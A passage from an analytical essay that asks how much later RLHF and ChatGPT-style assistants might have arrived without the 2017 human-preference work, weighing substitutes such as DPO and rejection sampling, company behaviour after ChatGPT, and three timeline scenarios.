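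These methods show that preferences could be used without reinforcement learning, but they are less useful for estimating when the technique would have arrived without RLHF. "Direct Preference Optimization" presented a shortcut to a goal that RLHF had already defined, and without RLHF, researchers would have had less reason to look for one. Rejection sampling is better evidence, because the ideas it needs already existed in 2019. OpenAI used best-of-n sampling in its 2020 summarization work, and Google's LaMDA chose replies in a similar way.

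Substitutes also do not have to work as well as RLHF to delay its invention. Huyen (2023) wrote that developers can skip pretraining, supervised fine-tuning or RLHF, but that combining all three works best in practice. A company that didn't know how much RLHF would help might have been satisfied without it.

Christiano also mentioned that models might eventually predict human judgments well enough that developers would need to collect few new ones. He said his team had discussed this route at the time. Anthropic's Constitutional AI went some way towards it in December 2022, though it still needed human comparisons for helpfulness.

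### What companies did after ChatGPT

Other companies moved quickly once ChatGPT showed there was a market. The journalist Karen Hao reported that Google's leaders treated ChatGPT as an emergency and merged the company's two main AI laboratories. She also reported that Meta's leaders, who had shown little interest in large language models after GPT-3, committed the company's resources to them. By 2024, open models such as Meta's Llama 3 were trained with supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization, and Tülu 3 added reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Developers of closed models used many stages of RLHF, according to Lambert and Timbers.

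These companies copied the method quickly, but that is weak evidence of how quickly they would have invented it. By then they had OpenAI's published method, experienced people to hire, and proof that the result would sell. Their behaviour before ChatGPT is better evidence. OpenAI had published a working method for summaries in 2020 and for general requests in March 2022, yet Google's and Meta's chatbots of 2022 did not use reinforcement learning. Companies that passed over a published method were unlikely to be close to inventing it themselves.

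On the other hand, researchers may have passed over preference-based fine-tuning because nobody had yet shown that an assistant was worth the expense. If so, a chatbot trained in some cruder way could have created the missing demand.

The later rise of reinforcement learning on checkable answers is also relevant to this question. A program can check a mathematics answer or a piece of code, so labelers and a reward model are unnecessary. Most of the remaining procedure is familiar from RLHF. The policy writes answers, each gets a score, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. DeepSeek trained R1 with a variant of PPO and a KL penalty.

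DeepSeek's algorithm reused only part of PPO. PPO normally trains a second network, called a value function, to predict how much reward to expect. DeepSeek's algorithm drops this network and compares each answer's score with the average for several answers to the same question. The Heidelberg translation group had used a similar method in 2017, subtracting the average score so far from each new score. Schulman expects value functions to return as models take on longer tasks, according to TeamDay's *John Schulman*, a summary of a later interview.

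Researchers used reinforcement learning on text with automatic rewards such as BLEU before they applied RLHF to language models, so someone would plausibly have tried it on mathematics and code even without any earlier work on preference learning. They would then have had a working reinforcement learning system for language models, and replacing the program that checked answers with a model of human preferences would have been a fairly small step.

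### Whether GPT-3 would have come on time

The argument so far assumes that large language models would have appeared on the same schedule. Anthropic's founders have said that they built GPT-2 and GPT-3 partly because smaller models were too weak for RLHF. Hao reports that in 2019, before Anthropic existed, Dario Amodei told her that his team wanted a language model "that humans can give feedback on and interact with".

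According to Hao, Amodei argued for training GPT-3 on all 10,000 chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer at once, while some colleagues wanted to scale up more gradually. In 2019, Irving brought DeepMind a memo from OpenAI that argued for scaling language models. Without researchers who wanted a model that could usefully discuss human values, GPT-3 might have been smaller or come later, and DeepMind might have been slower to follow.

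Christiano thought the case for harm was stronger for safety-minded people's help in training language models than for RLHF. In 2025, one critic of Anthropic guessed that without OpenAI, a product like ChatGPT would have arrived at least a few years later. The critic expected that whichever company came first would still have fine-tuned its models for many of the same safety features, because customers and regulators would have demanded them.

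Interest in human feedback was only part of the reason for all this. Alec Radford had built GPT-1 for other reasons, and several of OpenAI's leaders wanted larger models. Amodei also had evidence that models improve predictably with size. TeamDay quotes Schulman as saying that, with full hindsight, a few people could have reached the level of GPT-3.5 in 2018 or 2019. This suggests that a lack of knowledge and conviction held progress back. If so, when the technique arrived depended heavily on who had them.

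### Three scenarios

All three scenarios below are inferences, and they assume that GPT-3 still appeared in mid-2020.

The first possibility is that RLHF would have arrived with little or no delay. Schulman's team turns to language models after GPT-3, as it really did, and looks for a reward to train them with. PPO is available, and so are papers on learned rewards for summaries and on the KL penalty. OpenAI's real language team started in 2018 and had a polished method for summaries by September 2020, so it needed two to three years. At the same pace, Schulman's team would have finished between mid-2022 and mid-2023 if it started in mid-2020. It could have been quicker, because the real language team spent part of its time working with models that were too weak and building software from scratch.

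Without the 2017 work, someone would have had to try training on human preferences with no earlier success to cite. Christiano had met mostly scepticism about such training before 2017, and Google's LaMDA team later chose another method. ChatGPT's developers also had conversations, instructions and labelers' judgments that OpenAI had started collecting before the project began.

If the estimate also includes the work needed to build a product, the delay is one to two years. OpenAI took between three and four years to go from a new language team in 2018 to InstructGPT as its default in January 2022. The same process starting in mid-2020 would have finished between mid-2023 and mid-2024, about 8 to 20 months after ChatGPT's release. A stronger starting model would shorten the delay, while a later start or a failed approach would lengthen it. The 2017 team had trouble getting its Atari system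 to work, which suggests that failed approaches were likely. Habryka's observation that no unconnected laboratory had built such a system by early 2023 also fits this scenario better than the one with no delay.

The third possibility is that a company builds an assistant without RLHF. It trains a model to imitate good dialogues and highly rated answers, releases it in 2022 or 2023, and improves it by choosing among the model's own outputs. OpenAI sold models of roughly this kind for much of 2022, and Schulman thought that repeated rounds of supervised training could have come close to ChatGPT. Labs might then have used reinforcement learning first for mathematics and code, and added human preferences later. In that case, RLHF might have arrived several years late with little delay to useful assistants.

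Gwern has described a common criticism that safety research produced RLHF and so enabled the "ChatGPT moment". That criticism is strongest if, without the 2017 work, RLHF would have arrived one to two years later and no substitute would have sold. It is much weaker if a substitute would have worked, which comparisons of OpenAI's own models make at least as likely as a long wait. The Bing chatbot is the main reason to doubt this, since it suggests that a company might have needed several embarrassing releases to find a substitute that behaved well enough for the public.
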